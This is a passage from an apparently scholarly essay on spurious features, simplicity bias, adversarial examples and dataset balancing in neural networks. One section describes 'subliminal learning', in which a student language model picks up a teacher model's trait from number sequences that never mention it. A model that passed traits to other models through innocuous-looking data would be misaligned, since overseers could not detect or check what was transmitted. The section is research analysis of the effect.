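Hermann and colleagues support the experiments with a theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Let $a$ be the factor that multiplies a feature, and let $\mu$ be the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the spurious feature when

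$$a_s\mu_s > a_c\mu_c.$$

For example, $\mu$ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence once its factor is about 1.24 times as large as the other feature's. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. The proof for ReLU networks uses several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the proof indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

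Hermann and colleagues tested what makes a feature available in a picture by drawing a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. ResNet18 relied more on the larger object's colour, even when it was less predictive than the smaller object's. This may help explain why image networks often rely on backgrounds and textures, which usually cover more of a picture than an object's outline.

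They then trained the same network on bird photographs from Waterbirds. The kind of bird was 99% predictive of the label, and they varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than it would for a Bayes-optimal predictor given both features directly. They found the same pattern when networks classified celebrities as "attractive", with smiling as the other feature. But a real network has to learn to recognise the birds from a limited number of pictures, so there may be a good statistical reason for it to use the background more than this ideal predictor does.

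Changing the backgrounds gave more direct evidence. Accuracy on mismatched birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. The researchers chose these changes in advance, which also counters the objection that "available" just means "whatever the network uses". Hermann and Lampinen had found another independent sign of availability in 2020. When two image features were equally predictive, the network usually favoured the one that a linear rule could read more easily from its internal activity before training.

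### A proof that the spurious feature comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this process mathematically in a small non-linear network. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a random batch of examples at each step. Each example has $d$ values, all either $+1$ or $-1$, and its label is

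$$y = -x_1x_2.$$

The label is $+1$ when the first two values differ and $-1$ when they are the same. This exclusive-or (XOR) function always gives the correct label, but neither value predicts the label alone, and no linear classifier can compute the function. The third value, $x_3$, is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda < 1/2$ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

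The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training adjusts both its layers. Each unit has a weight on every input value and an output weight that determines which label it supports. Training has three phases:

- In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight. The unit then supports the label that $x_3$ indicates.
- In the next phase, the weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow, but the initial push they get is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are informative only in combination. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is $x_3$ on almost every input.
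- In the last phase, which takes up most of training, the spurious feature grows more slowly and suppresses the core feature.

The suppression has two causes. First, examples in the majority group now have large margins and a low loss, so they contribute little to each training step. Second, the large weight on $x_3$ determines whether a unit is active. A ReLU unit can contribute to learning XOR only through examples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ change whether it is active, and those examples become extremely rare.

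The minority examples still have a high loss, so they could reverse the process if there were enough of them. If $w$ is a unit's weight on $x_3$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the typical margin of a majority example, the weight changes at each step by approximately

$$\Delta w \approx \eta\,w\,\big(1-\lambda-\sigma(\bar{\gamma})\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight stops growing when the margin reaches about 2.2, and shrinks beyond that point. LaBonte and Muthukumar therefore assume that the minority's share falls towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of input values, $d$, grows. They also require a sufficiently wide network, small starting weights, small steps and large batches.

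Under these conditions, they prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. This holds after the number of training steps a similar network would need to learn XOR without the spurious feature, which they take from earlier work by Glasgow. The theorem does not rule out the network learning XOR with more training.

It also does not cover datasets such as Waterbirds, where the minority is a fixed share of the data. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only simulations and a simplified calculation for one unit. In the simulations, some units eventually learned XOR if the minority was large enough, while others kept the spurious feature. In the simplified calculation, with a starting core weight of 0.01, the core feature takes almost five times as long to overtake the spurious one when the minority is reduced from 10% to 1%.

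### Design choices and the data

These results support a more general argument by Hooker (2021). *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* argues that a model's bias depends on the developers' choice of model and training procedure as well as on the dataset. Some of these choices do more harm than others, and changing them can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data.

Hooker gives training length and differential privacy as examples of choices that can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example, usually by limiting that example's influence and adding noise, which can also make it harder to learn from a rare group. Training length matters in the XOR simulations because a network that stopped early would have learned the spurious feature but not the core one.

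She also points out that fixing the data is difficult because, as *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument, developers would need to know in advance which sensitive attributes cause harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. Her argument concerns harm to groups of people, not spurious features in general, but Hermann and colleagues support the same point with experiments. They trained linear and non-linear models on identical data, and only the non-linear ones had a large shortcut bias.

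The data still matter, as they do for the skews Nagarajan and colleagues describe, because the training algorithm's bias toward easily learned features only determines which of the correlations in the data a network uses.

### Why removing the bias would be costly

One defense of standard training is that networks would be useless without simplicity bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using rules that assign a yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. They trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested the networks on the other 64.

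There are $2^{64}$ (about 18 billion billion) ways to label the test strings, all consistent with the training data. A learner that chose among them at random would do no better than guessing. More generally, the number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, so most rules that fit the training examples are complex and wrong about new examples. An ordinary network can avoid these rules because its bias towards simple rules is strong enough to cancel this growth.

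To test whether the bias towards simple rules mattered, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the spread of the random starting weights in networks with tanh units. When the correct rule was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made considerably more errors on the test strings. They still strongly favoured simple rules, but not enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones. When the correct rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

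The benefit of a bias towards simplicity therefore depends on the task. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) also argues that the bias helps only if the data follow rules that are simple in a similar sense. Scimeca and colleagues accept that it usually helps when the test data resemble the training data, but argue that it can do harm after a distribution shift. For example, a shape rule and a colour rule may both fit the training set, but the simpler rule may fail after the shift.

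Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why networks generalise at all and how to make a reasonably good network better. Their evidence on the first question shows that some simplicity bias is necessary, but not that its usual strength is best for every task. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time even though perfect ones were available, so the bias was too strong even without a distribution shift.

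The need for simple rules also doesn't justify preferring features for every kind of availability. Mingard and colleagues measure a rule's complexity by how far software can compress the list of its answers. If a rule depends only on a feature's sign, multiplying the feature by 64 doesn't change the rule's answers, so the rule becomes no simpler. Yet Hermann and colleagues found that such a change could make a network prefer the less predictive of two features.

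## The case that the signals are real and only look meaningless to people

The explanations so far treat reliance on a spurious feature as a failure and differ over whether the data, the objective or the algorithm causes it. A fourth view is that many signals people call meaningless are real patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. It studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

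Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors occur because the classifier is sensitive to patterns that really do help predict the label. Many researchers had instead seen the errors as flaws in the classifier, caused for example by overfitting. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor an animal's ears or tail over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. On this view, the patterns look meaningless only because human perception is limited.

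### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive number $\rho$, when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho.$$

Now suppose an adversary may add to each input any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes below a certain size. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most harmful of these changes:

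$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$. The adversary can therefore make it point to the wrong label on average. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the strong feature scores 0.90 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second, while the average of the 10,000 weak features scores 0.95 on the first and −0.95 on the second.

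### Training without the non-robust features

The first experiment tested whether a network becomes harder to fool when its training images lack non-robust features. Nobody can list and delete these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used another network to filter them out.

They trained the filter on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training. This method changes each training image, within a set limit, in the way that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on the changed image, so the network has to rely mainly on features that survive such changes. For each training image, such as a frog, the researchers then took another image at random. They adjusted its pixels until the filter's last layer before the output responded to it almost as it did to the frog, and labelled the result "frog". The features the filter uses now matched the label. The rest of the image still came from the random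 one, so carried almost no information about the label.

Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way and tested it on ordinary images, with and without adversarial changes. In the table, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 alters a typical value by less than 0.01.

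| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images filtered by an adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Filtering the images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, even though the network still learned by standard training. So at least part of the vulnerability comes from the data. But the new network was much less robust than the network used to filter the images.

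The last row is a control that used a network from standard training as the filter. To a person, the resulting pictures look more like the random picture than the one that supplied the label, so most of the labels seem wrong. A network trained on them still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary trained network and chose a target class for each training picture. They altered each picture, too slightly for a person to see, until the network assigned it to the target class, and then labeled it with that class. In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, the target was the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog".

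They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

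The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for the reduced ImageNet, where dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing would score 10%.

The last row is the most informative because its training set paired every visible feature of a bird with the label "cat". A network that had learned those features would also label birds "cat" in the test and get almost everything wrong. This one was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something else. The faint pattern that made the first network classify a picture of a bird as a cat must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

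Ilyas and colleagues checked this by counting how often the new network gave the shifted label instead of the correct one, and found that it did so 16.2% of the time. When they repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to alter the images, the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test images and the correct one for 5.8%. It had no strongly predictive non-robust features to learn from, so it learned the visible ones.

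### The replies of 2019

Several researchers responded in the online journal *Distill*, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Some responses added evidence for the original claim. For example, Hendrycks and Gilmer showed that models can learn to classify images from the finest detail alone, even though people see nothing recognizable in it.

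*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) argued that robust features can still help predict the new labels when the targets are random. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an alteration can push it 0.1 towards the target. With random targets, the alterations raise the feature's average agreement with the new labels from 0 to 0.1, and a network could learn from that. Goh estimated that this leakage explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

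The leak can't explain the result with fixed targets. If every dog becomes a "cat" and every cat a "dog", the feature's agreement with the new labels is −1 before the alteration and −0.9 after it. The agreement is still negative, so learning the feature would lower accuracy on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues say this was one of their main reasons for including the fixed-target version.

Wallace suggested that the new network was only copying the old one, whose answers had guided the alterations. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, which rules out copying the weights. The new network must then be learning the features that the old one uses, which is their hypothesis. If those features were useless on ordinary images, the new network would do badly on ordinary images.

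The formal definitions held up less well under discussion than the experiments did. Goh showed that a useful robust feature added to a useless fragile one can count as a useful, non-robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the real data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the field needs a finer definition, but they point out that Goh's combined feature could not have produced their result. An alteration would reverse only the feature's useless part, so the new network would learn to link the useful part with the wrong label.

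### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples need not contain anything a network can learn from. He trained one network $f$ as the target of the attack and ten more, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. To alter a picture $x$ with label $y$ towards a target class $t$, he looked for a nearby picture $x'$ with a low value of

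$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The first term rewards a picture that $f$ assigns to the target class. The second rewards one that the other ten still classify correctly. A pattern that really belonged to the target class would tend to mislead all the networks, so this method avoids such patterns.

He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. The figures below are for alterations that change each colour value by at most 8/255.

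| | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations that fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Alterations that also fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered images: correct label on ordinary images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered images: shifted label on ordinary images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His alterations fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned only to match the visible features to the shifted labels. These adversarial examples exploit peculiarities of a single network.

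The first column also qualifies the original result. With standard alterations, Nakkiran's network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. When he instead limited the total size of the change, the network gave the correct label slightly more often, 33.2% of the time against 27.3%. Whether a network relies more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones therefore seems to depend on how the researcher alters the data.

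In another example, Nakkiran used images that were almost entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the images. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Yet a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile only later, as it fitted the wrong labels.

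Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing a network's flaws would not eliminate adversarial examples. Nakkiran's experiments are compatible with that claim, but they mean that a network's sensitivity to a strange pattern is no evidence that the pattern predicts anything. Researchers have to test whether the pattern helps on new, unaltered data.

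### Whether other learning methods can use the features

A feature that passes this test might still be of little interest, since a mark stamped on every picture of one class would pass too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed a stricter standard. A truly useful feature should serve many ways of learning, as the features people use do.

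They made versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a small collection with 200 classes, that contained only robust or only non-robust features, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on each version by four methods. One was ordinary supervised learning with labels. The other three train a network without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains the network to describe altered copies of the same picture in the same way.
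- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture.

To see what a network had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on its internal description of the images. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images, because some methods do better than others. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust features gave 88% of the normal accuracy with supervised learning and 86% with the diffusion model, while the non-robust features gave 65% and 14%. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method, while the non-robust features fell to 31% under the worst one.

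Li and colleagues found the same division when they tried to fool one network with adversarial examples made for another. The examples worked well between networks of different designs if both had learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular method of learning.

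These results count against treating the features as general information about the objects, since it would then be surprising that robust features work so much better for all four methods. They do not refute the claim that the features predict labels, because supervised learning could still use them. A method without labels may also miss a real pattern. For instance, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture gains little by representing a faint pattern that hardly changes any pixel.

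Li and colleagues also questioned the first of the two original experiments. They used AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks than Ilyas and colleagues had used, to test networks trained on filtered images. In one supervised setting, accuracy under attack was only 12.37%, and with the other learning methods the filtered images gave almost no protection. The data may therefore explain less of the vulnerability than the 48.20% in the first experiment suggests.

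### Artifact or undiscovered knowledge

A pattern that reliably predicts a label is not random noise, but it could be a processing artifact rather than a property of the thing in the picture. Processing artifacts arise from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. For example, the pitch of a train's horn always seems to drop as the train goes past. A listener who didn't know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but one who did could use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

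Some of a network's features could be artifacts of this kind, produced by its design, its settings and the way it transforms an image from layer to layer. Others could be real patterns that people can't perceive. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three, so they can see real differences between patches of plumage that look the same to us. In a field such as protein folding, where the relevant patterns may spread over a whole molecule, a network limited to patterns people can grasp might predict less well.

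The two cases need different treatment. Discarding every pattern that people don't understand would lose some useful discoveries, but trusting them all would repeat the listener's mistake about the horn. An artifact can also be useful once people know where it comes from and when it will mislead them.

One way to tell real signals from artifacts is triangulation, which social scientists use when none of their methods is fully reliable. They ask the same question in several ways and give more credit to an answer that keeps coming up. The experiment by Li and colleagues works similarly, and most of its evidence suggests that the non-robust features are artifacts of supervised learning. But it tests these features together, so a few of them could still be real discoveries.

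### Confident answers from a few pixels

The strange patterns in adversarial examples might come from whoever altered the images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead removed most of an image's pixels and left the rest unchanged. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

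They looked for the smallest set of pixels $S$ that was enough to keep the network confident in its answer $c$:

$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau.$$

$f_c$ is the probability the network gives class $c$, $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by an average value, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 99%. For CIFAR-10, they removed one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least.

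On average, the networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels to reach 99% confidence, which is about 50 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. They were slightly more confident on these subsets of pixels than on the whole pictures. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the subsets averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see the full images. On ImageNet, a widely used network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and many of these were near the edges of the picture. The pixels for a pizza showed mostly the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light showed sky.

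To test whether the remnants contained real signals, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on them. A ResNet18 trained and tested on 5% of each image's pixels reached 94.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.17% for whole images. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks contain patterns that mean nothing to people but are enough for a high score. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a network recognises objects.

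However, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the answer. A trained network that had seen the whole picture determined which pixels stayed, and their positions remain visible against the blank background. A new network could learn to infer the first network's answer from those positions. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class that the first network predicted instead of the true class. But that prediction was right about 95% of the time, so the positions could still reveal the true class.

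Two of their other results also suggest caution. When they kept a random 5% of the pixels, a newly trained ResNet18 scored 51.27%, which is five times the rate for guessing but far below 95%. When they instead used one ResNet18 to select the pixels, that network classified the reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but other networks trained on whole images did poorly on them. A second ResNet18 scored 25.8%. Scattered pixels therefore carry a good deal of information about the label, though probably less than the headline figures imply.

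Some evidence also suggests that these signals reduce accuracy outside the benchmark. When Carter and colleagues removed a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, ResNet18's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on ordinary images but rose from 75.08% to 80.35% on images with blur, noise and other distortions. They suspect that removing the pixels disrupted the spurious signals.

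### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models provide a more recent case of a signal that people can't see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generated unrelated data, such as continuations of number sequences. Then they trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, which didn't mention cats. The student sometimes acquired the trait anyway, and might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

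Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it with Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google.

A simple calculation shows why it would matter whether the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Let $\theta_0$ be their shared starting weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the weights on the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

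$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$d \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \geq 0.$$

To this approximation, the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to move it towards the weights that also made the teacher talk about cats.

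The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. The student then has a different matrix, and a step that brings its numbers closer to the teacher's has no particular relation to the change that gave the teacher its trait. Models from separate families start from different weights, so there is no reason to expect a student from one family to pick up the signal from a teacher in another. The numbers would carry information about cats only for a model closely related to the one that generated them.

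The calculation is only a sketch that covers one small step and assumes that the student trains on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas a language model trains on samples of text. If the trait comes from an instruction and not from training, the argument also requires the instruction to act much like a small change in the weights. The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It analyzes open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure.

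### How far a signal has to hold

The number sequences contain a real signal, in that a student can learn from it and change its behaviour. But nobody can learn anything about numbers or cats from it. Anyone defending a model's use of a strange signal therefore has to say where the signal holds, as well as show that it is real.

A held-out test can show only that a signal holds across the training distribution. Some signals, such as the traces of image resizing, may not hold outside it. Carter and colleagues took the training and test images from the same benchmark, so the high scores on 5% of the pixels show only that the signals hold within that benchmark.

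A signal that holds across datasets is less likely to be an accident of how one dataset was collected. Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence that non-robust features hold across datasets. They tested the networks from their second experiment on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images for the same ten classes. The network trained with fixed targets scored 44%, about the same as before, and the one trained with random targets scored 55%, down from 63.3%. So most of what the networks had learned was not specific to the original test set. But two sets of photographs can share cameras, file formats and framing habits, so a signal can hold in both without being a property of the objects photographed.

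To hold in the world, a signal must come from the things themselves, like the difference in the birds' plumage. Only then has the model learned something about them that people don't know. Researchers can test for this by changing the conditions that could produce the signal by accident, for example by photographing the same animals with different equipment and processing the files differently. The experiments on non-robust features did not do this. They show that the features predict labels in these collections, but not whether any of these features reflects a fact about the animals.

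## Does better data collection remove the problem?

If poor data collection causes the problem, models should stop relying on meaningless signals once people fix the data. Researchers have tried adding examples that contradict an unwanted pattern, removing examples that a model classifies too easily, and resampling so that all groups are the same size.

### A second picture for each question

VQA, a popular visual question answering dataset, contained many questions about photographs that a model could answer without using the photograph. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and always answering "yes" scored 87% on those beginning "Do you see a". The people who wrote the questions could see the photograph, so they asked about a clock tower only when it showed one.

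*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) balanced the answers to each question separately, because the wording of a question would still have predicted its answer if "yes" and "no" had only been made equally common overall. Crowd workers saw a question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and had to pick a photograph for which the question made sense but had a different answer. In the new dataset, VQA 2.0, most questions come with two similar photographs and two different answers, so a model that ignores the photographs must get at least one of the two answers wrong.

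The table compares a model that saw only the questions with the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also saw the pictures.

| Training data | Test data | Questions only | Questions and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, same amount | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, twice as much | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

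Both models did worse on the balanced test, which suggests that both had relied on the wording. With the same amount of training data, balancing raised the second model's score by about two points and hardly changed the blind accuracy, so the model was using the pictures slightly more. Another model had given the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs, and it still did so in 49.4% after training on balanced data. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because such similar pictures are hard to tell apart.

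For 22% of the questions, the workers couldn't find a suitable second picture, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. Goyal and colleagues think a larger choice of pictures would have reduced this share but not to zero, because some correlations reflect what the world is like.

### Removing what a model finds easy

Adversarial filtering uses a model to find the giveaways, so nobody has to know in advance what they are. In SWAG, a test built this way, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. A computer wrote the wrong answers, and those that a classifier could easily reject were replaced. A later algorithm, AFLite, repeatedly trains classifiers on part of a dataset, tests them on the rest, and removes the examples whose labels they predict most reliably.

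Filtering a dataset with models protects it only against similar models. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that the first models tested on SWAG scored 59%, but later ones reached 86%. On HellaSWAG, a successor with stronger filtering, scores rose from 47% to 93%. Models essentially solved such datasets within a year or two. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which larger models find subtler correlations and dataset makers respond with more aggressive filtering.

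The scores alone don't show that the models were exploiting correlations, because a model that had become better at judging what happens next would also have improved. Filtering has the same weakness, since an example may be easy because it contains a giveaway or because a competent model knows the answer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) found a related problem with the scores that researchers commonly use to select informative training examples. These scores depended largely on spurious features, so they were a poor guide to how difficult the core features were. Fazla and Hashemi developed a score that assesses the two kinds of feature separately. They report that standard training on as little as 10% of the data, selected with this score, did better than leading methods for reducing bias.

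Knowing what the giveaways are can also make filtering more effective. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. The answer to more than half of its counting questions was "2". They wrote filters by hand for each type of question, using statistics such as how often an answer was correct, and removed 54% of the 5,130 questions. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

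The gap between the two scores therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When an automatic procedure based on AFLite removed the same share of questions, the gap widened to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, while random removal left it at about 12.4. But the handmade filters also changed what the benchmark tested, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether to rewrite a suspicious question, vary the answers or accept the bias.

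### Making the groups equal

When researchers already know the spurious feature, they can discard examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training pictures. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four standard datasets, and the table gives the worst-group accuracy.

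| Training data | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal numbers of each label | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Equal numbers in each group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

Equalising the groups gave the best results on every dataset, even though it left far fewer training examples. Equalising only the labels, which requires no knowledge of the groups, lowered the average, perhaps because discarding examples at random left too few from the rare groups.

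The figures for standard training are much higher than the 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues found. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which required group labels for the validation examples. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 points for equal groups, so group labels were important even for models that didn't use them in training.

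Equal groups helped least on MultiNLI, where the spurious feature is a word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence. Only about 7% of the training examples contain such a word, but equalising the groups discards more than 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues think losing this data cancelled most of the benefit of removing such a mild correlation.

A method that works well on one benchmark may not work well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for methods, including resampling, of reducing reliance on spurious features. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

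More recent work shows that the groups don't have to be equal in size. If 90% of the cows and 90% of the camels stand on grass, the grass doesn't help a model tell them apart. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 different mixes of four groups, assuming normally distributed features. Accuracy averaged across the groups was 92.1% when the groups were equal, and at least about 91.8% for a tenth of the mixes. Data collectors may therefore be able to avoid the cost of gathering equal numbers.

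In some cases, the mix of groups in the training data hardly affects accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on versions of a dataset in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its training data included no older patients or only older patients. But a skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any of them. The mix tended to matter more when the model's internal representation already separated the two groups before this further training.

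### Signals that remain after balancing

Even when the groups are equal in size, other features may still predict the label. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) showed this with handwritten digits. Networks classified digits as small or large, and the colour of a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image usually matched the label. Balancing the colours across the labels raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84% on test data in which colour and label were unrelated.

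In a second version, the pictures also contained a green cross whose position correlated with both the label and the colour. When the researchers balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was 56%, compared with 65% on average, which suggests that the network was still using the cross.

In a third version, balancing failed. The strip had one colour if the label and a second factor were both 0, and the other colour otherwise. Balancing made the label independent of the second factor, but every picture with the first colour still had the label 0, so a network could use the colour to help predict the label. When the researchers tested the network on pictures in which the colour no longer depended on the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

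These datasets are artificial, and their designers knew everything that was in them. Schrouff and colleagues also balanced hair colour against gender in CelebA, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still far below the average of 84%. Further tests suggested that another factor remained unbalanced, but the researchers found no other recorded attribute that correlated strongly with hair colour. They suggest that several small effects may have combined, or that the factor was never recorded.

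### Balancing every combination

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing every feature, including those nobody suspects, cannot work, because too little balancing leaves spurious correlations and too much removes what the model is supposed to learn. Their first example is a training set of four phrases, labelled by whether they express approval.

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
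| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
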